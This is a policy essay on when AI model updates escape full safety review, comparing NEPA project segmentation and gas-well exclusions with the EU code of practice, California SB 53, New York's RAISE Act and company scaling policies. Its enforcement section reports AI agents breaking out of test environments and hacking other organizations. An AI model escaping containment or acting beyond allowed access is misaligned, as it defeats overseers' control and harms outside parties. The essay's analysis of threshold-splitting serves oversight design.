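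CEQ has since taken the opposite view. Scarlett advises that an agency's procedures may allow it to apply several exclusions to one action, such as one for a project and another for acquiring the land. The agency should then write a single determination covering the whole action, including any extraordinary circumstances. If several agencies are involved in the same activity, later agencies may rely on the first agency's exclusion if their own decisions don't add effects that the first agency did not account for.

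This guidance can't overrule the Ninth Circuit, but the Department of Agriculture has replaced the Forest Service rules that the court interpreted, so it is unclear how far *Friends of the Inyo* still binds the agency.

A single determination is better than two separate ones only if someone studies how the parts interact. Suppose an AI developer has one exclusion for light fine-tunes and another for new tools. It fine-tunes a model to write better code and tests the result without any tools. It also tests the old version with network access and finds that it can't code well enough to do any damage. Both changes pass, and the developer releases a model with both, without testing them together.

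The developer can run its tests on the version it intends to release, with all the tools and settings that users will have. It doesn't need to test every possible combination of changes, because it releases only one combination at a time. Testing them all would be expensive, since there are 26 ways to combine two or more of the five kinds of change.

### Gas wells approved one at a time

Section 390 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 created five exclusions for oil and gas work on federal land. Type 1 covers surface disturbance of less than five acres, up to a total of 150 acres per lease, if the agency has already analyzed the site. Type 2 covers a well at a site drilled within the past five years. Type 3 covers a well in a developed field, if a land-use plan or environmental review from the past five years treated such drilling as foreseeable. Types 4 and 5 cover pipelines in approved corridors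 and minor maintenance.

The Bureau of Land Management, which issues the drilling permits, told its staff not to check for extraordinary circumstances when using these exclusions. It argued that the usual rule did not apply because Congress had created the exclusions by statute.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first three years of this system in *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009). GAO collected data from all 26 field offices that had used the exclusions in fiscal years 2006 to 2008, interviewed staff at the 11 offices that handled the most permit applications, and read a random sample of 215 decisions. GAO warned that the sample's results could not be generalized, so it shows what kinds of mistakes the offices made but not how common they were across all decisions.

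The bureau had used the exclusions to approve about 6,100 of 22,000 drilling permits, or 28%. GAO found 6,897 uses for drilling and other work combined, 1,149 more than the bureau's headquarters had reported. Most of the difference arose because some offices approved several wells in one document and counted them as one use. Staff in 85% of the sampled offices had departed from the bureau's guidance, most often by failing to justify the exclusion adequately.

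GAO found no intentional evasion and said the errors appeared to be honest mistakes. Some of the mistakes made the total number of wells easier to see. For example, the office in Bakersfield, California, approved 23 wells in a single type 1 decision, although the bureau's guidance required a separate decision for each well. The requirement to approve wells individually gave some offices a reason to avoid development plans that group wells together.

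An official at the Pinedale, Wyoming, office said the well pads in one gas field were so close together that an ordinary review would have required more analysis of their cumulative effects. With the exclusions, the office approved a number of wells and their roads one at a time without that analysis. It used the exclusions for 1,498 drilling permits in three years, more than any other office.

Some of the bureau's officials replied that this analysis would have been redundant because the bureau had already studied cumulative effects in broader reviews, such as the EIS for a regional land-use plan or the development of a whole field. This is a good answer if the plan covered roughly the wells that companies later drilled.

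However, the broader plans did not always do so. In its 2003 plan, the office in Farmington, New Mexico, explicitly left the analysis of effects on specific sites to the permit stage, and the exclusion then let it skip that analysis too. In Utah, an official and an industry representative told GAO that the bureau had used type 2 to approve more wells in one area than its EA had analyzed. Under the bureau's guidance, type 2 did not depend on any earlier review. GAO counted 672 permits of that type among Pinedale's 1,498.

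There was also some evidence of a cumulative problem. According to the Environmental Protection Agency and others, ozone around Pinedale, Farmington and Vernal, Utah, had reached or exceeded the allowable level, partly because of emissions from wells that the bureau had approved with exclusions. The bureau's offices in these three places accounted for almost two-thirds of the permits that used exclusions. The exclusions removed an occasion to add up the emissions before approving more wells, though they did not cause the pollution by themselves, since a well with a full EA emits the same gases.

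The benefit of each exclusion was fairly small. Many officials said a typical use saved a few hours of staff time, because specialists did much the same analysis but wrote less of it down. The savings added up in the busiest offices, though.

### What happened to the oil and gas exclusions

In May 2010 the bureau tightened its guidance, partly in response to GAO and partly to settle a lawsuit over 30 gas wells in Utah. Staff now had to check for extraordinary circumstances and could no longer use type 3 on the basis of a regional land-use plan alone.

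An oil and gas trade association sued, and in August 2011 a federal court in Wyoming blocked the new guidance nationwide because the bureau had not asked for public comment first. The court did not decide whether the guidance was consistent with the law Congress had passed. Pool (2011), the bureau's deputy director, told Congress in *Impact of Energy Policy Act of 2005* that the bureau would write a proper regulation instead. After the ruling, the bureau told its offices to go back to its original 2005 guidance, which Pool acknowledged it had also issued without public comment.

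GAO eventually closed all three of its recommendations to the department as "not implemented". As of December 2016, Congress had not clarified the law, and the bureau had still not proposed a regulation when Capone and Ruple's *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions* came out in 2017.

That study contains the best available evidence on whether approving wells individually increases the damage. Capone and Ruple examined every drilling decision of this kind by the bureau's office in Buffalo, Wyoming, from 2011 to 2014. Wells approved under type 3 disturbed an average of 8.31 acres each, compared with 4.45 acres for wells that had an EA. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The difference for well pads alone was much clearer, at 4.03 acres compared with 1.70 (p = 0.0001).

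Capone and Ruple suggest that operators who plan wells together can share roads and storage tanks, and that public involvement may push companies to use less land. But the average EA covered about 12 wells and the average type 3 decision fewer than four, so part of the difference may reflect project size. An operator drilling only three wells has fewer chances to share a road, whatever the type of review.

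### Ten updates of two points each

Suppose an AI developer scores every update from 0 to 100 on some hazardous capability. It exempts an update from full safety review if the update scores no more than 2 points above the previous version. The reference model, which went through a full review, scored 50.

| Version | Score | Rise over previous version | Rise over reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
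| Reference model | 50 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| Update 2 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Update 5 | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| Update 10 | 70 | 2 | 20 |

Every update meets the rule, so the developer adds 20 points without a review. The fifth update reaches a score of 60, which the developer might have set in advance as cause for concern, but that update looks no different from the fourth. The court identified this danger in *Conner*. Chains of comparisons between medical devices can drift in a similar way.

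The developer could instead measure each update against the reference model, much as an air base has to compare a new hangar with one it has assessed. The first update would still be exempt, but the second would be 4 points above the reference and trigger a full review.

A fixed reference also helps the developer detect small changes that add up over several updates. Suppose chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so that the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). If each update raises the capability by 1 point, the developer will struggle to detect the increase by comparing one version with the next. After 10 updates the increase is 10 points, nearly five times the standard deviation of the difference, and a comparison with the reference model would show it clearly.

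The same noise causes false alarms. About 17% of updates that change nothing would still score more than 2 points above the reference and go to full review. The developer could reduce this to about 9% by testing the reference model many times and using the average, which it would have to do only once per reference model.

When an update passes a full review, it can become the new reference model. The score may still climb to 70, but reviewers will have looked at the total risk several times by then. If every update adds 2 points, half of them will need a full review, which is expensive but reasonable for a model changing so quickly. If a typical update adds only 0.2 points, the developer can release 10 before the model reaches the limit.

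A developer might object, as the bureau's officials did, that the original review already covered later changes. This would be convincing if the reviewers had also tested a version trained to score 60 and found that the safeguards still worked, but not if they had merely predicted that later updates would be minor. With such a test, updates could go ahead until the model's score approached 60.

Separate limits for separate skills can hide a combined effect, too. Suppose a cyberattack has six stages, and the model succeeds at each one 50% of the time. If the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). Then six updates each raise the success rate at a different stage to 52%. No test shows an increase of more than 2 points, but the model now completes the attack 2.0% of the time, about a quarter more often than before. In *Native Ecosystems*, the Ninth Circuit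 called for measuring effects across the whole forest. The equivalent for the developer is testing the whole attack as well as its stages.

### Why independent utility is a weak test for software

The independent utility test works fairly well for roads because a road that leads nowhere is obviously part of a larger project. But nearly every model update is useful alone, whether it makes the model faster, improves its Portuguese, or helps it with spreadsheets. A developer could show that customers would have used each of 10 updates without the other nine, so all 10 would pass the test even if together they made the model dangerous.

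FERC made a similar argument, that each pipeline upgrade added capacity. The court could answer it by looking at where the segments of pipe began and ended. A model has no physical route, and its development has no natural end point that would show when a project is complete.

The test can still help in some cases. If a developer adds a tool that the model can't use until the next fine-tune, the two changes are clearly connected, and the developer should review them together. But the fact that two updates are useful separately is very weak evidence that they are safe together.

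### Deliberate splitting and ordinary development

Suppose a developer has already trained a model that scores 60 and knows that releasing it would require a full review. Instead, it releases five copies saved during training, one after another, with scores of 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60. This is deliberate segmentation, because the whole project existed before the developer divided it.

A second developer releases an update that scores 52, fixes what users complain about, and repeats this until its fifth update scores 60. It could not have known what the fifth update would contain when it released the first, so it did not divide a larger update into parts. Its model is still just as capable as the other developer's.

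Internal documents can sometimes distinguish the two. One example is the regional official's letter in *Thomas*. GAO found that one office had begun approving 18 additional wells nearly two months before it approved the EA for the same location, and that the EA did not cover those wells. Staff appear to have known that the company intended to drill them.

Usually the evidence is more ambiguous. In 10 of the 15 type 1 decisions that Capone and Ruple examined, the operator had left out pipelines, power lines or other facilities that it might need later. Half of those 10 projects already disturbed more than four acres, close to the five-acre limit. Capone and Ruple do not accuse the operators of misrepresentation, but point out that the operators had a clear incentive to leave facilities out. The omissions may also be innocent, since a dry well doesn't need a pipeline.

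An outsider would find it just as hard to prove what an AI developer intended. If updates are compared with a fixed reference model, both developers have to do a full review at the second update, so no one has to prove intent. Intent still matters afterward, because the first developer has shown that it should not be classifying its own updates, while the second needs only the review.

The same approach works for limits on training. If a developer exempts fine-tunes that use up to 1% of the reference model's training compute, it could split a 5% run into five exempt ones. Applying the limit to all compute used since the last full review removes any advantage in splitting the run.

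## The EU exemption for models similar to one already assessed

The European Union already lets AI developers skip part of a safety review for a model that resembles one they have assessed. The rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models. This exemption is the closest AI counterpart to the Air Force's exclusion for similar actions.

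The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning dangers large enough to affect public health, security or society as a whole. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance in some other way.

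The independent experts who drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 mark within a few years. Many of those would be well behind the best models of their day, so an exemption for models no more capable than one already assessed would fit them.

### The full review under the code

Before putting a model on the market, a developer has to identify the systemic risks, analyze each one and decide whether it is acceptable. It must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. The developer then sends a Model Report with its results and reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

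The testers need enough time to do this properly, and the chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and test methods. A developer can run tests for several risks at once. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate time and access, unless the developer searched early and could not find any.

Developers also screen a model throughout its life with lighter tests, which are often automated. Each developer chooses what triggers these tests, such as a certain amount of extra training or a new group of users, and must justify the choice in writing. If a result is worrying, the developer has to test more widely or carry out a full review.

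### Choosing a reference model

Appendix 2 of the chapter sets three conditions for a "safe reference model". First, the developer must have completed a full review of the model, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its Model Report. Models that were on the market before the chapter came out are exempt from this condition. Second, the developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

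The chapter assumes that developers know enough about their own models to use them as references. A company could also use a rival's model, but only if it had all the information needed to review that model fully, including the weights.

These conditions apply to each risk separately. A model might serve as the reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, perhaps because someone has since used it to hack a bank.

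### Showing that another model is similar

The new model must meet three conditions of its own to count as "similarly safe or safer". After identifying the new model's risks, the developer must not foresee any way it could cause the harm in question that is materially different from how the reference model could. If the reference model could only answer questions about chemistry and the new one can operate laboratory equipment, the exemption probably does not apply to chemical weapons risk.

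The developer then runs "light-weight" benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, for general ability and for the dangerous skill. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

The developer must also know of no difference in the model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk materially, and have no other reason to think the risk has grown. The list of differences doesn't include the model's tools or who can use it. However, a powerful new tool would usually create a different way to cause harm, so the condition about foreseeable harms should cover most such changes.

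The developer must leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information when judging the benchmark scores and the known differences. The chapter does not give a figure for this margin.

The light benchmarks may take more work than their name suggests. Developers must run them under the chapter's general rule on model evaluations, which refers to the same demanding standards as a full review. Those standards include trying as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a real attacker would, so a quick automated run without that effort would probably not be enough.

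### What the developer can skip

| The developer may skip | The developer must still |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | Identify and analyze the risks, and test the model itself |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Monitor the model and report serious incidents |
| Updating the Model Report every six months | Update the report if its reasoning no longer holds |
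| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | Send the AI Office the full report and justify using the exemption |

To skip the six-monthly update, the developer has to show that the model is similar to one already assessed for every risk it has identified. The developer must still maintain safeguards and protect the weights from theft.

The exemption mostly removes outside scrutiny. The developer's own experts still have to do nearly all their work, whereas an agency that applies an exclusion writes no assessment. Scott made a similar complaint about the Forest Service, that its case-by-case exclusions saved little writing and mainly kept the public out. Skipping outside testing does save time and money, but that testing is the part of the review that depends least on the developer's honesty.

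Under a separate provision that may save more work, developers doing any full review need not repeat earlier assessments of a model that are still appropriate. For example, if an update changes only a model's coding ability, its developer could reuse much of the earlier analysis of manipulation. This resembles tiering, and developers can do it whether or not the updated model counts as similar.

### If the reference model loses its status

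New evidence can disqualify a reference model, for example if testers discover that it can help a novice make a nerve agent. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference for each model that relied on the disqualified one, or to complete all the assessment steps it skipped for those models.

The chapter does not require the developer to withdraw the similar models during those six months. But another of its rules lets a developer keep offering a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and the discovery about the nerve agent would be a strong reason to doubt that. The six months therefore make sense as a deadline for the missing outside tests, not as permission to leave a dangerous model in use. Six months is still a long time in this industry. At its pace in autumn 2026, when it released four models in seven weeks, Google would release about 15 more.

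### Updating a model that is already on the market

For most model updates, the more important rule is Measure 7.6. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools and more computing at run time, if they materially change the model's abilities or tendencies. They also include serious incidents, new kinds of use, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results.

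If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer has to complete the new report and a full review before releasing the change. For any other cause, such as a newly discovered flaw in an old test, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete them.

An update that does not materially undermine the earlier case needs no full review, no comparison with a reference model and no new report. The developer only has to keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them. This is closer to a categorical exclusion than Appendix 2 is, and its conditions are much looser. For instance, it has no list of excluded changes and no benchmark that every update must pass.

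Under the rule, the developer compares the updated model with the case in its last report rather than with the previous version. This is useful because a series of small changes should eventually count as a large one.

But a developer that never tested an update may have no grounds to believe anything is wrong. The main protection against this is the lighter testing at trigger points. A developer that runs those tests after every round of training will often find out when an update matters. If it runs them only every few months, it could release a dozen updates in good faith without learning that the sixth made the model much better at hacking.

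As a partial safeguard, developers must update the Model Report for their most capable models every six months, even if nobody has noticed a problem. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every risk. The last exception removes a fixed deadline for models that already had less outside testing.

It can also be unclear when a developer has released an update. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, describes how companies try out new versions on randomly chosen users or on public comparison sites. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". If such a trial counts as a release, the developer has to finish any full review before starting the trial. If it doesn't count,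 thousands of people could be using a materially different model during the review.

### Models from before July 2025

A developer can use an older model as a reference even if nobody has fully reviewed it. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market when the chapter came out.

One defense of the exemption is that people already have access to these models, so another one that is no more capable adds little danger. This is fairly convincing for common harms, which somebody would probably have noticed by now, but weaker for rare disasters, which a year or two without incident can't rule out. The Air Force's exclusion is stricter on this point because it requires an earlier finding of no significant impact.

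The provision matters less as time passes, because a new frontier model will score far above the models of early 2025 and its developer can't claim that it is similar to them. A small, cheap model might still qualify.

### Small increases and chains of references

The chapter sets no numerical threshold for a "minor" increase in capability, and the developer decides whether the resulting increase in risk is material. The developer has to explain its reasoning to the AI Office but doesn't need approval.

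If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may also send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late and provide a shorter one in the meantime. The shorter report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it can leave out the justification for using the exemption. The model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns why outside evaluators did not test it.

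It is less clear whether a model that received the exemption can serve as the next reference. A reference model has to have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", and a model that skipped outside evaluation arguably hasn't. The rule on lost status supports this reading, since under it the developer may later have to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full review.

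However, a developer could reply that the model never required outside evaluation, so it completed every required step. Under this reading, each new model could be slightly more capable than its own reference model, and the increases would add up over a chain of models. The stricter reading fits the text better, but the AI Office could remove the doubt with one sentence of guidance.

### How precisely a benchmark can show similarity

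Even a developer that wants to apply the rule strictly will struggle to measure small differences. If a model answers half of 200 questions correctly, chance alone gives its score a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.069

Its success rate on a much larger set of similar questions could therefore be from about 43% to 57%. The difference between two such models has a larger margin of error, about 10 points (6.9 × √2), because both scores are uncertain. On a test of 20 long hacking tasks, the margin for a single model would be roughly 22 points.

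If an update raises a model's true success rate from 50% to 55%, the updated model would still score no higher than the reference on a 200-question test about one time in six. A model identical to the reference would score higher than it almost half the time. Across 10 such tests with independent errors, the identical model would have well under a 1% chance of scoring no higher than the reference on all 10.

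Nobody could use the rule if they read it that literally, so developers need some tolerance. But if a developer treated any difference of less than 10 points as chance, the update that added 5 points would pass about five times in six, and the developer would benefit from using a small, imprecise test.

The safety margin should prevent this, because it makes uncertainty count against the exemption. One way to apply it is to require the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that any increase is smaller than some limit. With a limit of 3 points, each model would have to answer about 3,400 questions for an unchanged model to have an 80% chance of passing. The developer would need fewer if both models answered the same questions, because they will tend to get the same ones right. Still, writing thousands of expert-level questions about pathogens is expensive, and most people wouldn't call a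 test of that size a light-weight benchmark.

The chapter mentions large samples and statistical power only as examples of how a developer might show that its tests are valid. The exemption would be much easier to check if developers had to report the margin of error and the smallest increase the test could have detected.

### When further training creates a new model

A developer must fully review each new model before release, but it can apply the looser test of material change to a later version of the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret "model" very broadly. Under them, a model begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and it remains the same model whatever the same developer does to it afterward.

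The guidelines set no limit on how much further training a developer can do and still have the same model. Later reinforcement learning could use as much computing power as the original training run. The exemption is not complete, because the developer must keep assessing risks throughout the model's life. But the developer would have to decide for itself whether a new full review was due.

For comparisons between models, the chapter defines "model" more narrowly, as a single version. A developer can therefore compare a fine-tune with the version it started from, even though the guidelines treat the two as one model.

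Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's legal duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, emphasizes that this threshold never applies to the original developer.

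The threshold is high. Another company modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would need to use more than 10^25 to cross it. A fine-tune that used 1% of the original computation would fall far short, whether its purpose was to improve the model's legal letters or to remove its safeguards. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach the threshold and called the rule forward-looking.

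Its reasoning is that such a large modification will probably change the model significantly, in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. Even if so, smaller modifications aren't necessarily harmless. The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that a small fine-tune had changed the risk significantly. The original developer must also consider whether others could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer may count as the one making the change, because it controls the weights.

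The guidelines also give developers until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance with the law, and apply this deadline to a model's "entire lifecycle". Combined with the broad definition of a model, this seems to give a 2026 update to a model from June 2025 the extra time too. An outsider would have trouble checking whether a model is an update to an older one, because a company can give an old model a new name. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

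### Planned changes to high-risk systems

The AI Act has another set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps doctors treat patients. Before going on the market, such a system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the legal requirements. After a "substantial modification", it counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

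Some systems keep learning while people use them. Their developers can describe the expected changes in advance, and changes that stay within that description are not substantial modifications. For example, the developer of a hiring tool might plan for it to learn from each month's applications and set a minimum accuracy for every group of applicants. The assessment then covers this plan as well as the first version of the tool.

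This is a stronger basis for an exemption than resemblance to an earlier model, because someone has examined the actual changes. It also lets developers choose how broad to make the initial assessment. CERRE points out that a broader one takes more work but covers more of the later updates.

CERRE uses several cases to show that it can be unclear whether a change is a substantial modification. A retailer that starts using its hiring tool to decide on promotions, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates, has probably modified the tool substantially. It is less clear whether the retailer has done so if it only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, or lowers the score that applicants need to make the shortlist. The software company might also replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which could change the tool's accuracy considerably even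 though the retailer did nothing.

In another case, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky an operation is and a second to monitor the patient afterward. The second sets its alarm according to the first one's estimate. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the second system was designed around the old estimates and may now raise the alarm too late for some patients, even though a review of the update alone would have found an improvement.

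General-purpose AI is harder to fit into these rules because it has no single intended purpose to assess. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests after a substantial modification on aspects that the change didn't affect. That idea would carry over more easily. An AI developer could retest only some risks if it had good evidence that an update didn't affect the others.

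There is little experience with these rules yet. After a delay, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. This could encourage some companies to put off improvements, since a better version might subject them to the whole law.

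### Objections from companies and critics

Industry's main objection concerns how often companies update their models. CERRE, whose work on the subject had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, warns that treating every outside test as a release could impose significant burdens on companies that update often. Developers of high-risk systems will have a regulated way to test with real users, but CERRE sees no equivalent for general-purpose models. It also accepts that too generous an exemption for testing would undermine the law. For high-risk systems, it suggests that official guidance could list changes that do and do not count as substantial, much like a US federal agency's list of exclusions.

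Critics object that developers have too much control over the standards. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. The argument is about the whole law, but the meanings of "minor" and "material" in the exemption are good examples of such decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would leave companies free to make them but let others see what they chose.

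GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' tests for biological risk are hard to compare because their methods and baselines differ. This matters less for the exemption if a developer runs the same tests on two of its own models. The paper also raises a more relevant concern, that developers have mostly tested models as ordinary users see them and paid less consistent attention to programs that give trusted customers special access. Two models could be equally safe for the public while one is much more dangerous in such a program.

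### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, require a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first known inquiries concern a different problem. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations, and in October the Commission asked both companies for information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing their replies in early December. Formal investigations could begin in December or January. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents,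 because they happened during testing and the law exempts research.

The exemption for similar models does not appear in the published accounts of these inquiries. If a company has used it, the AI Office should know from the Model Report, but the public may not know, because companies that use the exemption don't have to publish a summary of that report.

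## When American law and company policies call for a new review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a *transparency report* when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Smaller updates need no report, so the meaning of "substantially modified" determines which updates are exempt.

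The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not specify how much a model must change to need a report. Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides this. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers must also publish reports, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide when a changed model needs one.

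SB 53 did not adopt the definition of a substantial modification in California's 2024 law on training data, which covers any update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including retraining and fine-tuning. A court might borrow that definition, but it fits SB 53 badly. It would cover a fine-tune that greatly improves a chatbot's Portuguese, which has little to do with the catastrophes SB 53 addresses: single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

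SB 53 also doesn't specify which "existing" model to compare an update with. It could be the previous version or the last version that had a report. A developer that always chooses the previous version could make ten modest changes in a row without a report, as in the example of ten updates of two points each.

The definitions of "frontier model" and the two kinds of developer may change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to them every year starting in 2027, according to the full text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This requirement does not cover the definition of "substantially modified".

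### Fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold

SB 53's definition of a frontier model is much better protected against segmentation. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

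A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold. If the developer then adds four rounds of reinforcement learning of 10^25 operations each, the fourth brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model, although that round used only a seventh as much computing as the original run. Splitting the fourth round into ten smaller ones would not change this, because the total would be the same.

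Total training compute only determines whether the law covers a model. Once a model exceeds the threshold, every later version does too, and the developer must still decide whether each one is "substantially modified". New tools and longer reasoning add nothing to the total, since neither involves training.

The law also does not cover some dangerous fine-tunes by other companies. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. A small company that downloads a frontier model's weights and removes its safeguards with a fine-tune that takes little computing power has no duty to report.

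### A duty to disclose

A developer may publish its transparency report at release, and no official has to approve it or even read it first. Like NEPA, SB 53 requires disclosure but does not forbid the harm. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out several stricter parts of an earlier bill, SB 1047, including yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

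For smaller developers, the report covers basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. These summaries cover the assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. SB 53 does not prescribe any tests, so a framework that requires very little testing of updates will lead to very short summaries.

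The law has some force because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, California's Attorney General, and no one else, can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Breaking a promise that used to be voluntary can now cost the company money, which is a good reason to keep promises but also a good reason to word them loosely. For example, a developer can't break its word if it writes "we may test updates" instead of "we will test every update".

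A developer can also rewrite its framework, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. So it could raise its threshold for what counts as a substantial modification first and justify the change afterward, whereas a federal agency has to gather its evidence before it creates an exclusion.

Employees may be the best check on updates released without a required report. Those who work on serious safety risks are likely to know about such an update, while an outsider sees at most a new version number. SB 53 protects these employees if they tell the Attorney General about violations.

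The reporting duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to others, and not if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't request these summaries.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal policy

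New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will have nearly the same trigger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows California's law in many respects.

New York requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the threshold is again 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only build applications on someone else's model are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* shows that New York has also copied California's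 provision that lets developers decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report.

The main difference for model updates is that New York will have a regulator. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If that power lets the office define "substantially modified", it could clarify the term, which California left open, for example by listing changes that always need a report.

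These state laws have no federal counterpart. In March 2026, Cooley described the states as acting "in the absence of federal legislation." Later that year, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI was still urging governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. For now, most of the detail about which updates need a review is in the companies' own policies.

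### Anthropic: from a compute multiple to periodic reports

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, set an unusually clear trigger for a new review. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, which meant either a fourfold rise in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so doubling the computing power and making training twice as efficient raises it fourfold.

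Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so small increases accumulated. If each update raised effective compute by 40%, it would reach 3.8 times the assessed model's level after four updates and 5.4 times after five (1.4^5), so the fifth would need an assessment. The six-month limit covered improvements that hardly affected effective compute.

Other companies used the same idea with different numbers. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests after a twofold rise in effective compute. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold rise or three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic had also started with three months. The companies chose multiples of two, four and six for much the same purpose, which suggests that none of them had strong evidence for its choice.

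In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the compute rule with Risk Reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as a group. Between reports, Anthropic has to publish a further discussion if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, a standard with no numerical threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, supports an industry-wide approach close to tiering, in which one analysis could cover a broad category of models instead of each release having its own. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and a model called "Model 2", and covers all other models in about a page. That may be enough for weaker models that work the same way, but it would be too little for a model with a new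 kind of access, even a weak one.

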